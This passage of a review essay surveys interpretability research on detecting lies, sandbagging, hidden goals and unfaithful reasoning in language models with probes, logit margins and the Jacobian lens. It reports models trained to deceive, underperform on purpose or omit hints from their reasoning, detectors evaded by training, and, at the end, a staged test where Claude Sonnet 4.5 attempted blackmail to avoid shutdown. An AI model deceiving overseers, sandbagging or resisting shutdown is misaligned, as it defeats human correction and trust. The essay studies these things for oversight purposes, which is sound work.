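Smith and colleagues are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare it with simpler behaviour in animals. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then go out to play. It may be planning to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the simpler explanation becomes more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned to respond to the name that way and isn't trying to mislead her.

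### Probes for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception directly. According to Cooney's team at the UK AI Security Institute, the same factual sentences follow instructions to be honest in some training examples and instructions to deceive in others. Only the instruction differs, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. The detector averages the probe's score over the words of a reply, with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies.

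The original paper reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney's team repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the cut-off. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The probe may still be good at ranking deceptive replies above honest ones, since Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 from the original paper. But a monitor needs a cut-off, and when the permitted false-alarm rate is so low, a small error in placing it can greatly change the detection rate.

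In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much hidden states help detect lies beyond the output alone. They used replies by four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of honest and lying replies. The models had been told to be truthful or to deceive, then asked whether factual statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect the lies without showing them the instructions.

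With 3,000 labelled replies, detectors that did not use hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.90. Detectors that also used one layer of hidden states reached 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Using more layers added almost nothing on average.

However, the text-based detectors were very weak. Their only input was a compressed count of the words in the question and the reply, and the largest had about 30,000 parameters. The lies were wrong answers about simple facts, so a language model that knew the facts could have recognised most of them from the text. The experiment therefore shows what hidden states add to word counts and a short summary of the output probabilities, but an overseer would normally have more information than that.

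The advantage also depended on the kind of lie. Detectors with full access to the hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind used in training but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new tests, the lie was an answer given under pressure that differed from the model's answer in neutral conditions, and the detectors were at chance for Llama 3.3 70B (0.49) and Mistral 24B (0.47). On this kind of lie, detectors did best with output probabilities and got worse when hidden states were added. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the larger set of numbers let the detectors fit features specific to the training lies, possibly including traces of the instruction to deceive. But some of these results may understate the detectors' performance, because Cooney's team found mislabelled examples in the part of *Liars' Bench* that applies pressure.

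### Models trained to deny something

A model told to lie has the instruction in its context. To study lies without such an instruction, researchers fine-tune models to have a secret and deny it. Such a model may have learned only to produce the denial, without representing the secret. Cooney's team examined seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them believed the secrets they were trained to deny.

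The team then trained 13 models of its own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and checked what they believed. One model treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine "contente". On questions unlike those in training, the two Qwen 3.6 models with a gender secret acted on it 78% of the time. Unlike a probe result alone, this is evidence that the models use the information as a belief.

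The table shows how three detectors performed on these models and on the original Qwen models when told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Told to lie: balanced accuracy | Told to lie: AUROC | Trained to lie: balanced accuracy | Trained to lie: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
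| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so it failed partly because its cut-off was badly placed. A language model that read the replies and the reasoning before them had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie. The comparison favours the model that read the text, because the team had kept only cases where the secret was visible in the reasoning.

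Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on eight models of this kind, seven from Cooney's team and one of their own. They trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations. In most of these, the text itself showed whether the last statement was false. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Their most flexible probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight models. They tested only lies that were recognisable from the model's reasoning and honest denials that weren't flagged, which excluded unclear cases.

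The same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so a monitor that reads only the conversation can't tell which it is. But for hidden goals, an overseer who can ask a follow-up question and see the model's output probabilities may not need its hidden states. Hollinsworth and colleagues also scored each denial by the model's logit margin for "No" over "Yes" after the follow-up question. This score's median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the hidden-state probe. The score needed no training, while the probe had been trained on a very large dataset.

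A probe that detects nothing is hard to interpret, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model shows. The model steers paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but it is trained to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. That may be right, but it needs independent evidence, because if every miss can be explained as a missing belief, no miss could count against the probe.

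They looked for such evidence with a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. This fits their view that the model did not represent the secret without the example, though the example may have made the lie easier to detect in some other way.

### Hiding an answer or not having one

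A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to tell the two apart with a method from forensic psychology called the concealed information test. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one.

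Dingeto's version takes the hidden state at the last token of each option in a multiple-choice question. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, it calculates the average difference w between the state for the right option and the average state for the wrong ones. Each option j of a new question then gets the score r_j = x_j · w, where x_j is its hidden state. The sign of concealment is the gap

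D = highest r_j − r of the option the model chose

If four options score 0.2, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.3 and the model chooses the first, D is 1.3. If it chooses the second, D is 0.

Across eight models told to hide their answers, the highest-scoring option was the right one 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions whose answers the models didn't know. The next table gives AUROCs for telling hidden answers from unknown ones. Dingeto trained the first model to sandbag. The password-locked model answers well only when given a password, and the third went through a safety procedure called circuit breaking.

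| | Hidden states | Visible behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag | 0.718 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

Hidden states added information beyond visible behaviour in both cases where Dingeto combined the two. Visible behaviour alone worked well in those cases because the models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Adding the direction w to the hidden state of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore appears to use at least some of the information the method extracts.

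The detector needs a copy of the model from before it was altered, which limits its use. An auditor with that copy and the answer key could ask the copy the questions, which is how Dingeto decided which answers were known. The hidden states would then mainly help show whether the altered model still has the knowledge. After a procedure meant to remove knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, the method's success rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to the level for unknown questions. Training a model specifically to evade the detector also lowered the success rate to that level, but the model kept its ability to answer, so a low rate can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

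### Politically censored models

Some models make false statements because of how their developers trained them for ordinary use. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models from China 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers chose questions that often produced false answers, so the results don't show how common they are in normal use.

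The models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, which suggests that they had the facts. Better evidence comes from fine-tuning Qwen3 VL 8B on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Over ten replies per question, the share of relevant facts that the model mentioned rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples didn't contain those facts, so the model must already have had them.

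Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false replies. The best method was to present a reply as another model's work and ask whether it was accurate. This did almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, a model without the same censorship. Linear probes trained on unrelated facts did worse than this method on Qwen3 32B and about equally well on Qwen3 VL 8B. The probes took less compute, but they revealed nothing that the models wouldn't also write when asked in the right way.

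Asking a model to confess was less reliable. Qwen3 VL 8B reported inaccuracies more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. Anyone who asks a model about its own honesty therefore needs to test the wording of the question first, just as they would need to test a probe on new kinds of lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested newer models on the same 90 questions, and all their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. They kept only replies that another language model had judged clearly deceptive or fully truthful. Half-truths and omissions, which are a large part of real censorship, would be harder to detect.

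These models can clearly state facts that they usually deny, but it is less certain whether the denials are lies. Developers may have trained the models to give approved answers to certain questions, and such an answer could be a reflex, like the dog's whining. The developers may intend to mislead readers, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model does. A model can also accept two incompatible answers, as Davidson and colleagues found when they retrained models on new facts.

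### When a gap is a lie

Suppose a probe indicates the right answer but the model writes a wrong one. To conclude that the model lied, we also need evidence that it believed the right answer and had a reason to mislead, and we need to rule out simpler explanations.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The fact may appear clearly in the conversation, for instance in the result of a search the model has just run. The model may give the right answer reliably once a researcher removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. Each can mislead, since a model may overlook a search result, or may believe something different when asked neutrally than it did under pressure. So it is worth also checking that the model acts on the belief in other tasks, as the French translation did. The probe's reading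 can only supplement this evidence.

To find out whether a model has a reason to mislead, researchers have to change the situation. If a model understates its mathematical ability because it expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences, it should stop when those consequences disappear. It should also adapt to what the listener knows, since a lie is useless if the listener can immediately check it. A model that repeats the same falsehood regardless is more likely to be following a learned rule. Reasoning in which a model plans to deceive someone is more direct evidence, unless training simply taught it to write such passages. Cooney's team had trained its models on such reasoning, so it also tested them on unfamiliar tasks.

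Simpler explanations for a false answer can often be checked from the output. Logit margins show whether the model gives the same answer to every question, and repeated samples show whether the false answer was due to chance. Asking for the whole answer again with a different opening can reveal whether the model committed to a wrong word early on. If the probe's output is also uncertain, confabulation is the better explanation. Role-play is harder to rule out, but it may help to ask the model explicitly, outside the scene, what is true.

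The model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions clearly fails this test, because its threshold offset explains most of the gap and it had no evident reason to mislead anyone. The model that writes "contente" and then denies knowing the user's gender comes much closer to passing. It uses the information, and its reasoning sometimes includes a plan to deny having it. But it may intend the user to believe the denial or may only have learned that a denial comes next, and a probe for falsehood can't distinguish the two.

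## Conclusions reached before the written reasoning states them

Reasoning models write a long text, the chain of thought, before they answer. Their internal state can disagree with this text while they write it, even if the two agree by the end. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe predicted its eventual answer, B, with more than 90% confidence. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

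Researchers often call such reasoning unfaithful, but that word covers three different claims:

- **The text is late.** The internal state already favours an answer that the text hasn't reached.
- **The text omits a cause.** Something influenced the answer, and the reasoning never mentions it.
- **The text misstates the conclusion.** The reasoning arrives at one answer and the model gives another.

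The "New World Order" example supports only the first claim. Written reasoning can include or omit the real reasons for an answer, whether it states that answer late or in the first line.

### Three ways to read unfinished reasoning

Boppana and colleagues studied R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used a corrected version of the MMLU exam and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

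- **Attention probe:** a classifier that reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most heavily.
- **Forced answering:** the researchers cut the reasoning off, insert the opening of an answer, and record the model's probabilities for the four letters.
- **Text monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and reports which option it leans towards, or "N/A" if it shows no preference.

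On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor matched their accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

A linear probe, which uses one token at a time, averaged 31.9% accuracy on R1's MMLU responses, barely above chance, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, so the probe's design alone doesn't explain the higher accuracy. The answer apparently isn't available in the same form at every token.

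Forced answering, which interrupts the model and asks for its answer, recovered much of the probe's signal without using hidden states. When the two methods disagreed early in R1's reasoning, forced answering was right more often. It did worse than the probe on smaller models trained to imitate R1, perhaps because their training included nothing like the sudden interruption. So interrupting R1 can reveal an early preference that its text doesn't yet show. The probe's practical advantage is that it avoids the extra computation forced answering needs at every point tested.

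### What the performativity measure captures

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in text without revealing an answer it already favours with confidence. To measure this, they compare how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rises as the reasoning gets longer:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

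Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a whole response, while the monitor's rises steadily from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, so performativity, the difference between them, is 0.4. The same calculation works with forced answering in place of the probe.

| | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
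| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1's reasoning is largely performative on MMLU, where most questions need only recall, and genuine on GPQA-Diamond, where questions take several steps. The results for smaller models fit this explanation. In versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the final MMLU answer was generally harder to decode early on than in the full model, presumably because smaller models can recall fewer answers and have to work out the rest.

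A value near zero shows only that the two accuracies rise at the same rate. If the probe were 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, performativity would still be zero. R1's value of 0.012 is therefore good evidence that its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond contributed to its answers, but not that the text revealed everything the probe could detect.

The monitor's instructions also widen the gap. It had to avoid solving the question itself, treat a neutral discussion of the options as no evidence, and prefer "N/A" to an early guess. These limits are reasonable for testing whether the text has stated a preference, but an overseer who wants to predict the answer has no reason to accept them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that R1 answers about 90% of MMLU questions correctly, so a monitor that answered the questions itself could often have predicted R1's answer before reading any reasoning.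 The MMLU result shows that much of the reasoning was unnecessary, but not that the hidden states held privileged information.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that training mainly rewards correct final answers, so a model has little reason to be brief or to announce its answer early. This is a plainer explanation than "theatre" implies, since the word also suggests an audience.

### Second thoughts and early stopping

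The remarks such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" that often appear in chains of thought would be a misleading sign of uncertainty if a model wrote them just as often when its answer was never in doubt. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of 522 R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. In those responses, about one step in 50 contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a correction, compared with one in 22 in the other responses. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, with about one per 19 steps compared with one per 10.

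The paper's abstract says that such remarks appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe detects large shifts, but these numbers don't support a claim that strong. The timing is also unclear. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the size of the window. A "Wait" is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but weak evidence that its preferred answer changed at that moment.

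Sometimes the probe's answer changes at the same point as the written reasoning. In a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence grew to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

If the probe is confident early, a developer could stop the reasoning there and save computation. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the detailed results for R1, which use different cut-offs, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. So even on the hard questions, where the reasoning was supposedly genuine, half of it could be cut with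 little loss of accuracy. Accuracy did fall slightly, so some of the later reasoning did correct mistakes.

### Tool decisions before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions that models make before they start reasoning. They gave Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B a request and a list of software tools, and the models had to decide whether to call one. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe may have been enough here because it always read the same position, whereas the probe that failed on R1 had to work at any position in the text.

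The probe's AUROC fell early in the reasoning but was close to 1 by the end. Its predictions before the reasoning and at the end agreed more than 80% of the time, so the decision may have changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases.

However, a reader can often predict the decision from the prompt. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the model probably won't call it. The probe may therefore have detected whether a suitable tool was available rather than what the model had decided. A classifier given only the prompt would help distinguish the two, but the main results don't include one.

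Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried to change the decisions by adding or subtracting a steering direction, the average difference between the hidden states that precede tool calls and those that precede other replies. According to the abstract, this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results at the greatest steering strength, with reasoning on.

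| | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Adding a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect didn't come from disturbing the hidden states in general. But the researchers edited the hidden states both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the model had represented before it began to reason. With reasoning turned off, the same edits flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen's decisions. If the decision had been fixed in advance, reasoning shouldn't have made it so much easier to change. Either the edits changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision, or the longer text gave the edits more tokens to act on.

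The reasoning usually supported the decision that the edit produced. When a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the edit, it noted the same problem, speculated about what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the original and altered responses for the 62 tool calls that the edit induced in Qwen on When2Call. They agreed on how to classify 58 of them, including 53 in which Qwen's reasoning invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. Edits that prevented a call more often led to long hesitation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen deliberated over whether the search tool also needed the state, then asked the user for more details.

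The prompt contained no information about the edit, so we can't treat the model's failure to mention it as concealment. The experiment shows that a model can write fluent reasons for a decision that had another cause, but not how often this happens without an edit.

### An early guess and a settled answer

A single early reading can't show that a model had already decided on its answer. Forced answering makes the model choose a letter, and a probe trained to predict the final answer will produce a prediction, whether or not the model has settled on anything. Similarly, a student who has to name an answer before working on a problem can do so without having made up their mind.

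Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, propose a stricter standard, based on output probabilities alone. They asked Qwen3 4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required five lines of text ending in a verdict. At each token they computed

δ = log probability of the "yes" answers − log probability of the "no" answers

δ works like a logit margin, but for complete answers. The model counts as committed from the first point where δ favours its final answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88%, provided the preference doesn't flip before the verdict appears. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which appeared after 37 to 54 tokens. In a replication with stricter formatting, it committed closer to the verdict.

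A person reading the reasoning might also know the answer before the model states it. For example, the last line adds nothing once the text has given the sum as 24. Zhang and colleagues say that an early commitment doesn't prove that the later text is unfaithful or has no effect. They also don't equate commitment with belief, and the model sometimes committed to wrong answers.

R1's 215 steadily confident responses, 41% of the total, meet a similar standard, although the probe is a less direct measure than δ because of how it was trained. In these responses, R1's answer seems to have been fixed before it started writing. In the rest, the probe's early reading may have reflected a guess that the reasoning could still overturn, as it did in the Python question.

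Even when a model's preference stays stable, its answer may still depend on the reasoning. Someone who checks a sum and finds no mistake keeps their first answer, but would have changed it if they had found one. Researchers can test for this dependence by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting off the reasoning of Claude models or inserting mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

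### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A researcher has to know what influenced an answer to catch an omission. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic therefore added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

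The researchers then rewarded a model in training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic notes that the quizzes were artificial and easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, and that leaving out its real reasons might be harder for a model on a task that needs one.

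These rates are now mainly of historical interest. In *Lie to Me*, Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or updated open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Across 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models disclosed the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and varied little with model size. Models disclosed a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

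R1's rate in this test was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but this doesn't show that R1 became more open. Young's hints were more explicit, the service that ran R1 may have used an updated version, and the judge may have been more lenient. The choice of judge has a large effect, and R1's rate on the same responses was 94.8% under a second method. That method searched for key phrases first and used three other models to judge unclear cases.

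A hint can also appear in the reasoning but not in the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with it.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

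The search terms included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which a long chain of thought may contain for other reasons, so the first figure is probably somewhat too high. The models still differed widely. GPT-OSS 120B used such words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 final answers, while Qwen3.5 27B usually used them in both.

None of these experiments required access to hidden states. The researchers detected a hint's influence by asking the question with and without it, and in most cases the chain of thought mentioned what the final answer left out. Whether an overseer gains anything from a model's internals therefore depends partly on whether the overseer can already read the model's reasoning or only its answer.

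### Reasoning that reaches 24 and an answer of 48

A model can also reach one conclusion in its reasoning and then give another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the report published with the model, describes a behaviour in training that it calls "answer thrashing". In one example, the model correctly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, but kept writing 48. It said it was writing 48 by accident, corrected itself several times, and joked that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 once more, but gave 48 as its final answer.

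Anthropic often saw distressed reasoning on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. In one transcript, the key had rewarded the answer 48. When researchers traced the source of the model's "48", they found an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model read the problem. A tool that describes hidden states in words also pointed to a memorised answer. The analysis covers only this transcript, and Anthropic did not observe such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use.

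The behaviour persisted in the later Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's system card for that model has a section on it. *Answer Thrashing*, a third-party summary of the card, reports that it occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts and was about 70% less common than in Opus 4.6.

The triangle problem is better evidence than the "New World Order" question that an early internal answer can determine the output. On the "New World Order" question, R1's reasoning agreed with its early preference, so either could have produced the answer. Opus 4.6 gave the memorised answer to the triangle problem even though its reasoning contradicted it. The text openly gives both numbers, so the model wasn't hiding what it had worked out. The chain of thought shows that the model could do the geometry, though someone who saw only the final 48 would assume it couldn't. The hidden states help to explain why it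 still gave the wrong answer.

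## Turning internal states into words

A probe can detect only what its training labels mark. A probe for deception can't show that a model has noticed a bug or concluded that a test is staged. Claude Opus 4.6 once worked out that a triangle's area was 24 and then answered 48. A probe for memorised answers would have helped only a researcher who already suspected memorisation. Other tools list or describe what a hidden state contains, so the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand what to look for.

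### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's state into logits. The tokens with the highest scores are a guess at the next word, as if the model had skipped its remaining layers. In late layers these are often sensible words, but earlier layers represent information differently, and the tokens there are mostly fragments.

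Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a replacement called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the pattern in a hidden state that makes the model more likely to write that token, either next or later in the text. It then lists the tokens whose patterns are most active. The calculation has three steps:

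1. Measure how a tiny change to each number in a hidden state would change each number in the final hidden state, at the same position and at every later one. These rates form a table called a Jacobian. If raising one number by 0.01 raises a number in the final state by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.
2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one table per layer.
3. Multiply a new hidden state by the table for its layer, convert the result into token scores as the model does at its last layer, and list the highest.

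In symbols, for a hidden state h at layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the matrix that produces the logits, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before W_U. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, gives the logit lens.

The averaging is there because a pattern might promote a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. What remains after averaging is the pattern's usual effect, so the list contains words that the model is generally disposed to write when it is in that state. It may never write them in the text at hand. (The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness, but the lens can be useful whether or not that comparison holds.)

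One test question had the answer "red", which the model could reach only by first identifying "Mars". From lower to higher layers, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" in the lower ones. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output from each layer, showed "red" from about a third of the way up. This training makes it a poor choice for finding where the internal state differs from the output.

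The Jacobian lens found the unspoken step most reliably across six kinds of prompt where that step was known, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. He points out that versions of the lens restricted to the next token did only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. Most of the measured advantage therefore comes from including words the model might write later.

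### Swapping one word for another

A word on the list might only accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it, as with the probes that decoded information the model didn't use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word's pattern for another's and left the rest of the hidden state alone:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

The two columns of V are the patterns for the two words, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and c holds the amount of each pattern in the state. σ swaps the two amounts, so a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

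The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They then tested 50 such questions, drawing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

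The pattern for "spider" might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers at different layers. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

A single edit can also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Sonnet gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency became the yuan. The method worked best on countries, where 42 of 48 swaps succeeded. All 48 swaps between number words failed, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the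 lens has the wrong patterns for them. Across four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Most failures occurred when the original word had been only weakly active.

The researchers also compared the lens with ordinary probes. They built a probe for each unspoken step without using the lens, then split each probe's direction into a part that a few lens patterns could express and a remainder. The lens part held 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, or 6% when the researchers kept the remainder from reactivating the lens patterns. So most of what these probes detected had little influence of its own on the answer.

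### What the lens misses

The model can also use information without relying on the lens patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Sonnet answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish.

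Sometimes the information doesn't appear in the lens readings. To continue a text with lines of equal width, a model must track how many characters it has written. Sonnet broke its lines in about the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions and Sonnet answered 46. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where Sonnet broke its lines.

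An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information or isn't using it. The lens patterns account for at most a tenth of the variance in the hidden states, and in the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise. The swaps show that a small part of the state can determine an answer, so the small share isn't a serious objection by itself. Gurnee and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that enough training could make some kinds of misbehaviour as automatic as the line breaks.

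They also removed the ten most active lens patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly fell on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate steps were then in the text. If so, the lens should add the most information when a model does several steps of reasoning without writing them down.

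Another limit is that the vocabulary contains only single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it shows up as "black", which a reader must recognise as part of a longer word. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how its words are related. Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions. The template lens learns patterns for about 12,700 whole words from passages where each word would come next, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The oracle lens produces short phrases. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it produced "this dosage be toxic" before the model had begun its reply. But it needs two more trained models, while the Jacobian lens needs only one multiplication per layer.

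### Recognising a staged test

Anthropic has a test in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The lens listed "leverage" and "black" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. The lens had already listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before Sonnet had written anything.

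To find out whether this recognition affected what Sonnet did, Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for 28 words and fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the test 30 times each, with and without the edit.

| | Unedited | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

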